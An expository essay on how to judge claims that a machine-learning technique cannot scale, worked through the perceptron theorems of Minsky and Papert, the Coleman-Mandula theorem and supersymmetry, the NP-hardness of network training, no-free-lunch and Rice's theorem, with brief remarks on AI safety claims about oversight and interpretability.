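# No-go claims in machine learning: how to judge an argument that a technique cannot scale

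## What a no-go claim says, and the two ways to misjudge one

A no-go claim is a statement that an approach cannot reach a stated goal, whatever resources people add to it. For example, physicists have good reason to believe that no perpetual-motion machine can work. Machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, has a long record of such claims. Some kept researchers away from neural networks, and later from learning without labelled examples, for longer than the evidence justified, while others still stand. People now make similar claims about AI safety, for example that nobody will be able to work out what a large AI system is computing, or that people cannot supervise systems more capable than themselves. Funders and regulators have to act on these claims, often without being able to check the mathematics.

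A no-go theorem is a no-go claim with a mathematical proof, and it holds only under the assumptions of that proof. *No-Go Theorems* (Lipton and Regan, 2013) summarizes the form as "You cannot do X by an argument of type Y." People tend to forget the Y. For example, Greek geometers wanted to cut any angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass, and in the 1800s mathematicians proved that no such construction works for every angle. But it does work for some angles, such as 90 degrees, and the rest can be trisected if a single mark is allowed on the straightedge. The requirement that the straightedge be unmarked is a loophole, meaning an assumption of the theorem that one can drop to make the goal achievable.

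### Networks, training and scale

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Large networks have billions of weights, which are set during training. The network produces an output, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this many times. This procedure is called gradient descent.

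Labelled data are examples paired with the right answer, usually written by a person, such as a photograph marked "cat" or an email marked "spam". Unsupervised learning uses unlabelled data, which are examples without those answers. It includes the main stage of training a language model, in which the network predicts the next word of ordinary text and the text supplies the answer. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same examples equally well. The one that training reaches depends on the method's inductive bias, which is the preference for some solutions over others that it has before it is given any data.

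A method scales if it keeps working, at an affordable cost, as the problem or the system gets larger or more capable. People can catch a chatbot's mistakes by reading every answer when it gives a hundred answers a day, but at a hundred million a day, hiring enough readers would be too expensive, even if each reader were just as good. So "this cannot scale" may mean that the method stops working or that nobody can afford it, and the two claims need different evidence.

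### Four kinds of support

No-go claims vary greatly in how well they are supported. The strongest are backed by theorems, like the one about trisecting angles or those about the perceptron, an early learning device.

A computational hardness result shows that a goal is reachable in principle but that the resources needed grow too quickly to be practical. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Many people have hoped to rewrite it as a small linear program, a list of simple constraints that standard software solves quickly. Lipton and Regan discuss a theorem showing that any linear program that extends the standard geometric description of the problem needs a number of constraints that grows exponentially with the number of cities. (If a number doubles with every added city, forty more cities multiply it by about a trillion.)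 They also list ways around the theorem. It is an established result that a solver can handle an exponentially long list of constraints if a fast routine can find a constraint that a proposed solution violates. They also suggest that several small programs might together cover the problem. The theorem doesn't rule out either approach, though neither amounts to a fast algorithm for the travelling salesman problem.

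Another kind of no-go claim extrapolates from a trend. Someone might observe that errors fall by a tenth each time the training data double, and conclude that reaching the target accuracy would take more text than humanity has written. This is a forecast, not a proof about what is possible, and it assumes that the curve keeps its shape and that nobody changes the method.

Finally, a critic may argue that a technique lacks some necessary ingredient, for example that a program trained only on text cannot know what "red" means because nothing in the text connects the word to the colour. Arguments like this are easy to state but hard to test, though mathematicians can occasionally turn one into a theorem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the impossibility theorems that bear on AI into five groups by mechanism: limits on deduction, limits on induction, indistinguishability,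 unavoidable tradeoffs, and intractability, which is the paper's name for computational hardness. Indistinguishability is a missing-ingredient argument with a proof that if two different causes produce exactly the same observations, no quantity of those observations will tell them apart.

Their survey also shows that labels can mislead. A large table lists results under the heading of impossibility theorems, with a column for whether each one has a proof. Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, is listed as unproven. Yampolskiy's own argument that AI is uncontrollable is listed as proved, but without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions". A reader who looked only at the names would be much more pessimistic than the proof column justifies.

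### What a no-go theorem leaves open

Suppose the proof is sound. What follows? Less than one might think, according to the philosopher of science Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, who takes such results apart into their elements. There is a goal, G. There are physical assumptions, P, which somebody has to express in some mathematical form, M, and all of this happens within a framework, F, such as a particular theory or model. The theorem derives a consequence from P, M and F, and the consequence contradicts either the goal or some well-supported piece of background knowledge, B. That is all it does. It establishes that these things do not fit together, so something has to go:

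not G, or not P, or not B, or not F, or not M.

Dardashti means the line as a list of directions for research, not as strict logic, because the elements depend on one another. A no-go theorem does not single out G as the element to reject, though people usually read it as "not G". Someone who is surer of the goal than of the mathematics can just as well reject the mathematics.

In machine learning, the goal might be a network that recognises spoken words. P would cover the assumptions about the data and the available computing power, M the idealised network that stands in for the real one, and F the choice to consider the hardest possible inputs instead of ordinary speech. An engineer can change any of these without changing the goal.

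The exact goal also matters because, as Dardashti points out, ruling out a demanding goal does not rule out a weaker goal that the demanding one would imply. In safety, the demanding goal is often certainty. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits on deduction rule out "100%-guarantees" of security, but the theorems behind those limits do not settle whether a system can be safe enough to use.

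Dardashti's main example comes from particle physics. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of nature the same. Spacetime symmetries shift, turn or speed up a whole experiment. Internal symmetries exchange one kind of particle for another, as when a proton replaces a neutron and the strong nuclear force acts much as before. In the 1960s many physicists hoped to merge the two kinds into one larger symmetry. A scheme called SU(6) had already sorted particles of different spin into common families. *Coleman-Mandula theorem* (Mandula, 2015) calls it strikingly successful at that, but it did not respect relativity, and attempts to repair it failed. After several narrower theorems, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that spacetime and internal symmetries can coexist but cannot mix in a relativistic theory whose particles scatter off one another. They listed five conditions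 for the theorem, one of which they described as "technical and ugly". Work on merging the symmetries largely stopped after the proof.

One more condition was missing from the list. Physicists describe a continuous symmetry by its generators, the tiny changes from which they build up the large ones, and a rule for combining these generators. Coleman and Mandula took for granted that the generators form a Lie algebra, in which the rule for two generators A and B is the commutator, AB − BA. West (2025), in *The discovery of supergravity and its early development*, calls this the hidden assumption. If some of the generators follow the rule AB + BA instead, a mixed symmetry becomes possible. This symmetry, now called supersymmetry, exchanges bosons and fermions, the two classes of particles. Algebras of this wider type had been in the literature since the mid-1950s.

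Three groups found supersymmetry independently between 1971 and 1974. Yuri Golfand and his student Evgeny Likhtman, in Moscow, were first, but their paper drew essentially no attention in the West. Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov, in Kharkov, wanted to explain the neutrino. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, were extending a two-dimensional model from early string theory to four dimensions. Dardashti writes that none of the three groups was trying to combine internal and spacetime symmetries, and that none of their first papers cites the theorem. This account seems too simple for Golfand. Shifman, in *Introduction to the Yuri Golfand Memorial Volume Many Faces of Superworld*, reports that Golfand's search in the late 1960s came partly from a wish to get round the no-go theorems or else to find new ones. Castellani (2025), in *From Symmetry to Supersymmetry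 to Supergravity*, quotes a recollection by Golfand and Likhtman that mentions only finding new ones. The other two groups do seem to have found the gap in the theorem without looking for it. Nobody appears to have found it by dropping the five published conditions one at a time, which would not have worked because the condition that mattered was not among them.

A defender of a written-off approach can take only a little comfort from this. The gap turned out to be narrow. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius proved a successor theorem, and Mandula remarks that it restricts the possible supersymmetries just as tightly as the old one restricted ordinary symmetries. A loophole also does not guarantee a useful result. Physicists wrote tens of thousands of papers applying supersymmetry to real particles, yet Shifman (2022) concedes in *The Inception, the Concept and the Second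 Life of Supersymmetry* that the Large Hadron Collider had found no sign of the partner particles in the expected range.

Dardashti draws a bolder lesson, that no-go theorems are at first best read as "go theorems", which show what one might change in order to succeed. The qualification "at first" matters. Dardashti's other cases are also theorems that somebody later got round, so they don't show how often that is possible. Dardashti does accept that the case for impossibility gets stronger when people explore the alternatives and these fail too. That seems right, and it means that failed attempts are part of the evidence.

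### The two errors

Anyone acting on a no-go claim can go wrong by dropping an approach that would have worked or by funding one that cannot work.

Researchers who drop a workable approach lose whatever it would have produced, and nobody sees the loss. Physics again has a well-documented case. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what most physicists took for a proof that no deeper theory of "hidden variables" could complete quantum mechanics. The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that the proof assumed what it set out to show, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1963 two physicists who did not know of her objection were still calling von Neumann's answer "rather decisive", and the general view changed only after a 1966 paper by John Bell. Dardashti counts this among the cases in which a no-go theorem halted a whole research programme without giving good grounds for it.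 Such an error is also hard to correct, because people who leave a field stop running the experiments that might have shown them wrong, and students do not train in a subject that their teachers consider dead.

Funding a hopeless approach wastes money and careers and takes resources from the alternatives. The failures are at least visible, though supporters can always reply that the method needs more data or a larger computer, and in machine learning that reply has been correct often enough to be hard to dismiss. Sometimes the work proves useful elsewhere, though funders can't plan on it. Shifman recalls that physicists devised Yang-Mills theory in 1954 to describe a certain family of particles, for which it proved useless, and that twenty years later it became the basis for the theory of the strong force. AI safety carries a further risk, mostly absent from physics, that a company will release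 a powerful system because it trusts a method of checking that does not work, and that other people will be harmed as a result.

The choice is rarely all or nothing. A small group can keep a doubtful approach alive cheaply, which guards against the error that hides itself, while the large sums and the decisions about release wait for better evidence. How small the group should be, and how long the wait, depends on how good the no-go claim is. Six questions help to judge that:

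1. Which part of the claim has a proof, and which part is a guess?
2. Does the result cover the inputs that occur in practice, and the method as people actually use it?
3. Which quantity is supposed to grow, and how fast does it grow when somebody measures it?
4. If the approach lacks some information, can that information come from elsewhere?
5. Have many varied attempts failed, and for a reason that people understand?
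6. How much should the word of the person making the claim count?

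## Separate what was proved from what was guessed: the perceptron

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians at MIT, published a book of theorems about the perceptron, one of the first machines that learned from examples. Towards the end they also speculated briefly about more complicated machines, for which they had no theorems. Many readers took the whole book to mean that neural networks were a dead end. The theorems are still true, but the speculation turned out to be wrong, which became clear only in the 1980s and after.

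### A weighted vote

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron at Cornell in the late 1950s. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine. It had a "retina" of 400 input points in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 intermediate units that each received signals from at most 40 of those points, and eight output units. The connections from the retina to the intermediate units were fixed, and training adjusted only those from the intermediate units to the output units.

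Minsky and Papert, in *Perceptrons*, reduced the machine to a definition. Take a figure X, made by blackening some points of a grid, and a set of simple tests φ₁ to φₙ, each of which gives 1 or 0 for any figure. A perceptron multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ,

where the α's are the weights and θ is the threshold. The designer, or a training procedure, may set the weights and the threshold to any values. The tests stay as they are.

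The tests also need some limit, because otherwise a single test could compute the answer to the whole problem and the definition would exclude nothing. In a diameter-limited perceptron, the points that each test depends on must all lie within a circle of a given size. In an order-restricted perceptron, the points can lie anywhere, but each test can depend on only a limited number of them. The impossibility theorems below hold for perceptrons with limits like these.

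### Four inequalities

The smallest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and one test per input, which just reports its value. The task is XOR: answer yes if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Call the weights α and β. The four possible cases then require:

- both inputs 0, answer no: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first input 1, answer yes: α > θ
- only the second input 1, answer yes: β > θ
- both inputs 1, answer no: α + β ≤ θ

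Adding the second and third lines gives α + β > 2θ. By the first line θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and therefore α + β > θ. That contradicts the fourth line, so no weights will do. (Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, set out the same kind of conditions for the opposite question, whether the two inputs are equal.)

The machine gets all four cases right if we add a test that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, with a weight of −2. With weights of 1 on the single inputs and a threshold of 0.5, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0. But the added test depends on two points at once.

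Minsky and Papert measured this by the order of a predicate. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about a figure, and its order is the smallest number k for which some perceptron can answer it using only tests that each depend on at most k points. XOR has order 2. "Are more than fifty points black?" has order 1, because counting black points only requires tests of single points.

Order is hard to guess by intuition. Deciding whether a solid figure is convex (has no dents or holes) has order at most 3, even though it seems to require a judgement about the whole shape. The figure is convex if no two black points have a white point midway between them, so each test needs only three points. Combining two easy questions, however, can make a very hard one. Divide the grid into three equal regions A, B and C. "Does A have more black points than C?" has order 1, and so does "Does B have more black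 points than C?" But Minsky and Papert proved that no fixed order is enough to decide, on grids of every size, whether both are true.

How the order grows with the grid matters more than its value on any one grid. If the order stays at 3, a larger picture needs more tests, but the tests don't get larger. If the order rises with the size of the grid, each test has to cover more of the picture, and the perceptron is no longer making a hard judgement by combining easy ones.

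### Four figures

Theorem 0.8 in the book states that no diameter-limited perceptron can tell whether a figure is connected, meaning that all its black parts form one piece. The proof needs only four figures. Suitable ones can be drawn with three long horizontal bars, one above the other, each several times longer than the widest test. At each end, a short upright joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar, and the two choices at each end give the four figures.

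If both uprights go up, the bottom bar is left on its own and the figure is in two pieces. If both go down, the top bar is left on its own. If one goes up and the other down, all three bars are connected. Suppose some diameter-limited perceptron gets all four figures right.

1. Sort its tests into those that reach the left end, those that reach the right end, and the rest. The bars are so long that no test reaches both ends.
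2. Start with both uprights up. The figure is disconnected, so the total, S, is at or below the threshold.
3. Flip the left upright. The figure is now connected, so the total must rise above the threshold. Only the left-hand tests can have changed. Call the rise a.
4. Go back to the start and flip the right upright instead. The total must again rise above the threshold, this time because of the right-hand tests alone. Call this rise b.
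5. Flip both. Every left-hand test now gives the result it gave in step 3, and every right-hand test the result it gave in step 4, so the total is S + a + b. But S + a was already above the threshold and b is positive, so the perceptron answers "connected". The figure is in two pieces, and the answer is wrong.

This is the XOR argument again, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs. It is a no-go theorem in the full sense because it holds however the weights are found, so more training examples or a faster computer would make no difference.

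Order-restricted perceptrons do no better on large grids, because the order of connectedness grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Minsky and Papert report that on a 100-by-100 grid whose opposite edges are joined, some tests would have to cover many hundreds of points. The task is easy for an ordinary computer program, which can scan the grid and trace the edges of the figure while keeping track of only two positions at a time. The theorem therefore establishes a limit on one type of device and doesn't show that the task is hard for others.

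### Parity and the size of the weights

Parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd, is the worst case. Its order equals the number of points in the grid, so at least one test has to cover every point.

The proof in the 1967 paper uses symmetry. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so a perceptron that computes it will still do so if someone shuffles the points or averages its weights over every possible shuffle. After the averaging, the total depends only on the number of black points, n. If no test covers more than k points, the total is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. This polynomial has to be at or below the threshold for n = 0, above it for n = 1, at or below it again for n = 2, and so on until the whole grid is black. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k must be at least the number of points. The XOR result is the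 case with two points.

Suppose the designer accepts tests of every size. Minsky and Papert considered the simplest kind of test, which gives 1 if all the points in a set are black, with one test for every possible set. They showed that for the machine to separate odd from even by a fixed margin, the weights of tests on n points must average more than 2ⁿ in absolute value. That is more than a million for 20 points and a 121-digit number for the 400 points of the Mark 1. Storing all the weights would take twice as many bits as listing every figure with an even number of black points. Training would also be hopeless, because learning the largest weight would take at least 2ⁿ presentations of the all-black figure.

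These numbers were a response to a theorem that supporters of the perceptron liked to cite. Rosenblatt had correctly claimed that if suitable weights exist, his training procedure will find them after a finite number of corrections. Minsky and Papert reply that this guarantee is not very reassuring, because a machine with a finite number of settings could also find suitable weights by trying every setting, so the time the procedure takes is what matters. This may be the most durable advice in the book, since it applies to any learning machine, including those for which nobody has an impossibility theorem.

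### What they guessed

The loophole in the theorems is their assumption that the tests are fixed in advance. This assumption is stated openly in the definition of a perceptron, whereas Coleman and Mandula left their crucial assumption off their list. If the tests are themselves adjustable units, the machine has two layers of weights, and training might find the extra test that solved XOR.

Minsky and Papert knew this. Their 1967 paper shows how a two-layer machine can compute parity with about one inner unit per point. The first inner unit switches on if more than 0 points are black, the next if more than 1 are, and so on. The output unit adds the results with alternating signs, which gives 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, without the enormous weights. Yet Minsky and Papert were "quite certain" that such successes were misleading and that deeper geometric properties would stay out of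 reach. For connectedness, they conjectured that the number of inner units would have to approach the number of closed curves one can draw on the grid. In the same section, they admitted that they did not understand these machines very well. Order was no longer a useful measure, and the averaging argument did not apply to the inner weights.

The famous passage is in section 13.2 of the 1969 book, and Olazaran quotes it at length. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to machines with many layers. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason why none existed.

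Olazaran treats this wording as a hedge against being proved wrong. A kinder reading is that Minsky and Papert were accurately stating how much they knew. Either way, the passage contains no argument. It follows some 230 pages full of proofs, which may be why so many people gave the word "sterile" more weight than Minsky and Papert had claimed for it.

By the time the book was reissued in 1988, neural networks were back in fashion, and Minsky and Papert added an epilogue with a new conjecture. They expected that hill-climbing, which improves a solution by small steps, would not work well on large networks except for problems of low order. Gradient descent is the form of hill-climbing used to train networks. Papert (1988) summed up their worry in *One AI or Many?*. He wrote that networks "scale very badly" and that the new work might be "built on quicksand", because all of it used toy-sized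 problems and no theory showed that the results would hold at a realistic size.

Papert's main example was a small network that had learned XOR, taken from *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 book by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group that had done much to revive the field. The network needed 2,232 training cycles. In each cycle it received one of the four possible input pairs and a signal indicating whether its answer was right. Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He thought it was slow because it had to learn to answer yes for both one-zero and zero-one, and each of these is much easier to learn alone than both are together. He and Minsky had proved that, for perceptrons, combining tasks in this way can make learning arbitrarily harder. He wanted researchers to presume that new networks had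 the same problem until somebody showed otherwise.

This was a fair demand for evidence, but it did not show that the technique would fail. The figure of 2,232 cycles is one measurement at one size, so we cannot tell from it how quickly the number of cycles grows with size. Papert was right that no theory guaranteed success on large problems, but no theory ruled it out either.

### What still stands

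| Statement | Support at the time | Today |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold unit over two inputs cannot compute XOR | Proof | True |
| No diameter-limited perceptron can recognise connected figures | Proof | True |
| A perceptron for parity needs a test that covers every point | Proof | True |
| Two-layer machines need a huge number of units to recognise connected figures | Conjecture, 1967 | Not refuted by later networks |
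| Extending the perceptron to many layers is sterile | "Intuitive judgement", 1969 | Wrong |
| Hill-climbing on large networks works well only for low-order problems | Conjecture, 1988 | Wrong as a general rule |

Today's image recognisers and language models are networks with many layers, all trained together by gradient descent, so multilayer networks did not prove "sterile". Their success also makes the 1988 conjecture very hard to defend, because a network can hardly name the animal in a photograph, wherever it stands and however large it appears, by weighing tests on three or four pixels each. There is still some truth in the conjecture, since parity over many inputs remains hard to learn from examples, even for networks large enough to compute it.

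The success of modern networks has no bearing on the 1967 conjecture about connectedness. The conjecture concerns machines with exactly two layers that must be right about every possible figure. Modern networks have more layers, and people use them for tasks where being right most of the time is good enough.

Minsky and Papert had imagined that either a convergence theorem or a proof of failure would settle the matter, but neither did. Researchers instead found a workable way to train the inner layers, back-propagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. People used it because it worked, although it has no general guarantee like the one Rosenblatt had for the perceptron.

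### Who had already left

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and what they told him does not fit a popular version of the history very well. In that version, Rosenblatt made wild claims, the book exposed them, and the money then moved to symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers give a computer explicit symbols and rules. Olazaran quotes a 1988 account along these lines.

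Some claims about the perceptron were wild. The US Navy, which was funding it, presented it to the press in July 1958. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. But the reporters saw only a simulation that could tell, in 97 out of 100 trials, whether a square was on the left or the right of a field.

In his technical writing, however, Rosenblatt was frank about the limits. His 1962 book lists fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier layer of a multilayer machine. One of the problems he found most baffling was separating a figure from its background, which is closely related to connectedness. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to show what a single layer cannot do. He added that machines with several layers can compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general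 way to train the inner layers. Both works appeared at least seven years before Minsky and Papert's book.

The three main American groups all got stuck on that problem. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group could train a machine with one adjustable layer followed by a fixed one, but not two adjustable layers. Widrow recalled, roughly, "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." Around 1965 he turned to adaptive antennas and filters, where the training rule that he and Marcian Hoff had invented for single-layer networks worked very well. Engineers later used the rule in modems and in devices that remove echoes from telephone lines.

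At the Stanford Research Institute, Nils Nilsson wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure existed for training all the layers of a machine. The project was also running out of money. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. By 1966 they were working on a mobile robot called Shakey.

Only Rosenblatt's group at Cornell carried on. He was building a perceptron called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak, but he could not get enough money to work on the scale he wanted. His main supporter, the Office of Naval Research, gave small grants. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give millions, but it backed symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Growth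 in American science funding also slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget required research to have a direct military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

So most researchers had left the field before 1969, but this does not clear Minsky and Papert entirely. Minsky had been attacking perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s, and he and Papert started on the book in 1963. Their arguments circulated long before it came out. Charles Rosen, who led the work at SRI, recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Olazaran therefore describes the book as the last push in a controversy that was already going against neural networks.

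### Whether the book killed the field

The book's effect after 1969 is separate from the earlier departures. According to Olazaran, people widely read it as showing that the whole approach was worthless, although its theorems covered only single-layer machines. Few objected. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, wrote in a 1970 review that no perceptron enthusiast would regard the single-layer machine as typical. He saw it as a temporary step that Minsky and Papert had mistaken for the finished design. Widrow thought the theorems irrelevant because his group had moved on to far more sophisticated networks. Both were right about what the theorems covered. But neither could point to a good general method for training a machine with several layers, so a funder in 1970 was comparing proofs about single-layer machines with an undemonstrated promise about multilayer ones.

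Block also questioned whether the tasks mattered. People cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots, or easily tell which of the two spirals on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. If the aim was to imitate human perception, failing at these tasks was acceptable. This is a good reply for a psychologist, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants a machine to do better than people can at a glance.

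Minsky himself provided some of the strongest support for the view that the book killed the field. In a 1981 magazine profile he said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too thorough. It had settled all the easy conjectures, which left students nothing to start on, and ten years went by without another significant paper. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, complained that Minsky and Papert had drawn sweeping conclusions about the whole field from one line of research, and that they had met his results with indifference and political hostility.

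Papert gives a third account. He retells the revivalists' story as a version of Snow White, in which he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill the princess so that her sister, symbolic AI, can keep ARPA's money. He admits to "some hostility" and says that they were driven partly by seeing funds and effort go to what they considered misleading practical applications. But he denies that they meant to kill anything. By his count, more than half of the book is about surprising things that perceptrons can do. He blames the culture of AI, in which everyone was looking for one universal mechanism and therefore wanted a verdict on each candidate. In that setting, readers were bound to take a careful account of what a machine cannot do as a rejection of the machine.

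The three accounts conflict less than they seem to. The leading American groups left because they could not train several layers, and the book then gave everyone else a respectable reason not to try. Olazaran goes further, arguing that scientific controversies end through rhetoric and the gathering of allies, never because one side has the better evidence. That seems too strong here, since the theorems were correct and the training problem really was unsolved. But his evidence supports the narrower claim that the theorems did not logically justify rejecting many-layered networks. Some researchers, such as Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, mostly outside AI.

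It is harder to say how much was lost. Papert makes a relevant remark while arguing a different point, that the revival of the 1980s was a matter of intellectual fashion and had not needed powerful new computers. He writes that the influential demonstrations all ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If he is right about the machines, then for some sixteen years the main thing missing was a well-known way to train the inner layers, and very few people were looking for one.

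## Check whether the result covers the inputs and the method as used

Back-propagation gave researchers a way to train the inner layers of a network, but no guarantee that it would find good weights. In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that the training problem is intractable in general, even for a network of three units. This gave reason to think that no method could offer such a guarantee. The proof is correct, yet engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights, so what the proof covers must differ from what engineers do.

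### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. For example, checking a school timetable for clashes is quick, but finding one without clashes may take very long. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. An NP-hard problem that is in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, despite decades of work on thousands of them. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, has not been proved.

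Running time here means worst-case time, the time an algorithm takes on the hardest input of each size. An algorithm counts as slow even if it is slow on only one input in a trillion. So if the conjecture is true, NP-hardness means that every algorithm will be slow or wrong on some inputs. But we can't infer from NP-hardness how common those inputs are, or whether any will come up in practice.

### Three units and a seating plan

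Blum and Rivest's network has n inputs, each 0 or 1. Two hidden units read all the inputs, and an output unit reads only the two hidden units. All three units work like perceptrons. The problem is to decide whether, for a given list of labelled examples, there are weights and thresholds with which the network gets every example right.

The proof translates a problem already known to be NP-complete, set splitting, into this question. Imagine a host who wants to seat n guests at two tables so that none of several cliques ends up entirely at one table. Each guest becomes one input of the network, and the host writes down these training examples:

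- all inputs off: the answer should be yes
- one guest's input on: the answer should be no (one such example per guest)
- the inputs of one whole clique on: the answer should be yes (one per clique)

Suppose for now that the output unit accepts only if both hidden units do. If training succeeds, at least one hidden unit rejects each guest's example. Seat a guest at table 1 if unit 1 rejects the example, and otherwise at table 2. No whole clique can end up at table 1. Unit 1 accepts when all inputs are off, and if a whole clique were at table 1, switching on any one member would lower the unit's total enough to make it reject. Switching on all the members would lower the total further, so unit 1 would reject the clique's example, which it has to accept. The same argument applies to table 2, so the seating plan works.

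In the other direction, a working seating plan gives the weights directly. Each hidden unit gives weight −1 to the guests at its own table and weight n to everyone else, and fires when its total exceeds −½. Blum and Rivest then add three inputs and six examples that rule out any other behaviour by the output unit. A fast training algorithm would therefore solve every seating problem fast, and so every other problem in NP.

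Later work made it harder to avoid the result by changing the details. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) lists extensions of the result to ReLU units, a type common in modern networks, and to networks with a fixed number of inputs. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) places training in a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP. But it acknowledges that its proof uses an architecture chosen to be difficult, and that people may not need the exact optimum in practice.

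### Why training works anyway

The theorem applies to a fixed network and arbitrary examples, whereas an engineer has particular examples and can choose the network. If the network has one hidden unit for every yes example, the weights can be set without a search, because each unit can switch on for exactly one combination of inputs and the output unit can answer yes if any of them is on. The difficulty of training therefore depends on the size of the network relative to the data. Blum and Rivest also proved hardness for some networks with as many as n² hidden units, but the hard cases there need more examples than hidden units.

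Changing the inputs can help too, as Blum and Rivest show. One version of their network, with an XOR unit at the output, is also NP-complete to train. Yet a single perceptron can fit any examples that this network can fit if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. With 100 original inputs, the perceptron receives 5,050 in total, and standard linear programming software finds the weights quickly. Blum and Rivest say that, despite their result, a different network and encoding could still make a hard training problem easy.

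Engineers also accept approximate answers, and a network that gets 98% of its training examples right may be good enough. But a lower standard does not always make training tractable by itself. Blum and Rivest cite a proof by Stephen Judd that, for specially built networks, training remains NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right. A lower standard helps when the data are also benign. In photographs, for instance, many features each give some hint of the right label, so a small improvement in the weights usually produces a small improvement in accuracy. The examples in the seating proof contain no such hints unless the seating problem is easy.

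None of this explains why a trained network does well on new inputs. The network with one unit per yes example has memorised its data and would output no for every other input. Performance on new inputs depends on the method's inductive bias, which hardness results about fitting examples do not address. Researchers still do not fully understand why gradient descent on large networks has such a useful bias.

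### All labellings and all programs

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which are about inputs a learner has not seen, as proof that no general-purpose learner can exist. Suppose the inputs are the eight strings of three bits, and a learner has seen the right yes-or-no answer for six of them. The other two can have four combinations of answers. If all four are equally likely, any guess is right half the time on average. The theorems generalise this result. Averaged over every possible labelling of the inputs, all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs, which for yes-or-no questions means no better than a coin toss.

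The average gives every labelling the same weight, and nearly all labellings are noise. Strings of 20 bits have 2^1,048,576 possible labellings, and programs of up to 1,000 bits can produce fewer than 2^1,001 of them. A learner that does well on labellings with a short description must do worse than chance on some others, but hardly anyone will want to learn those. The theorems still show that a learner needs inductive bias, and that no amount of computing power can replace it.

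Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, is about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has the property. For example, no checker can always decide whether a program ever prints the word "fire". Such a checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had proved unsolvable in 1936. To find out whether some program Q ever stops, one could write a new program that silently runs Q and then prints "fire". The new program prints the word exactly when Q stops, so deciding whether it prints "fire" would also decide whether Q stops.

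The theorem rules out a checker that is always right about all programs. People can still prove things about one particular program, write programs in a restricted style that makes proofs easier, or use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Engineers have proved in this way that the flight-control software of certain airliners never divides by zero. The theorem also does not apply to a neural network that reads a text of limited length and writes a reply of limited length, because a checker could in principle try every text. With 50,000 words to choose from, however, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 words, so the checker would never finish. Anyone who claims that such a network cannot be checked therefore needs an argument about how much computation checking requires.

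### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove formally that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are at best decoys.

Guerzhoy (2024) describes and disputes the argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof concerns an imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has samples of situations paired with what a person did in each. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a given length, that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. This very low standard makes the theorem stronger.

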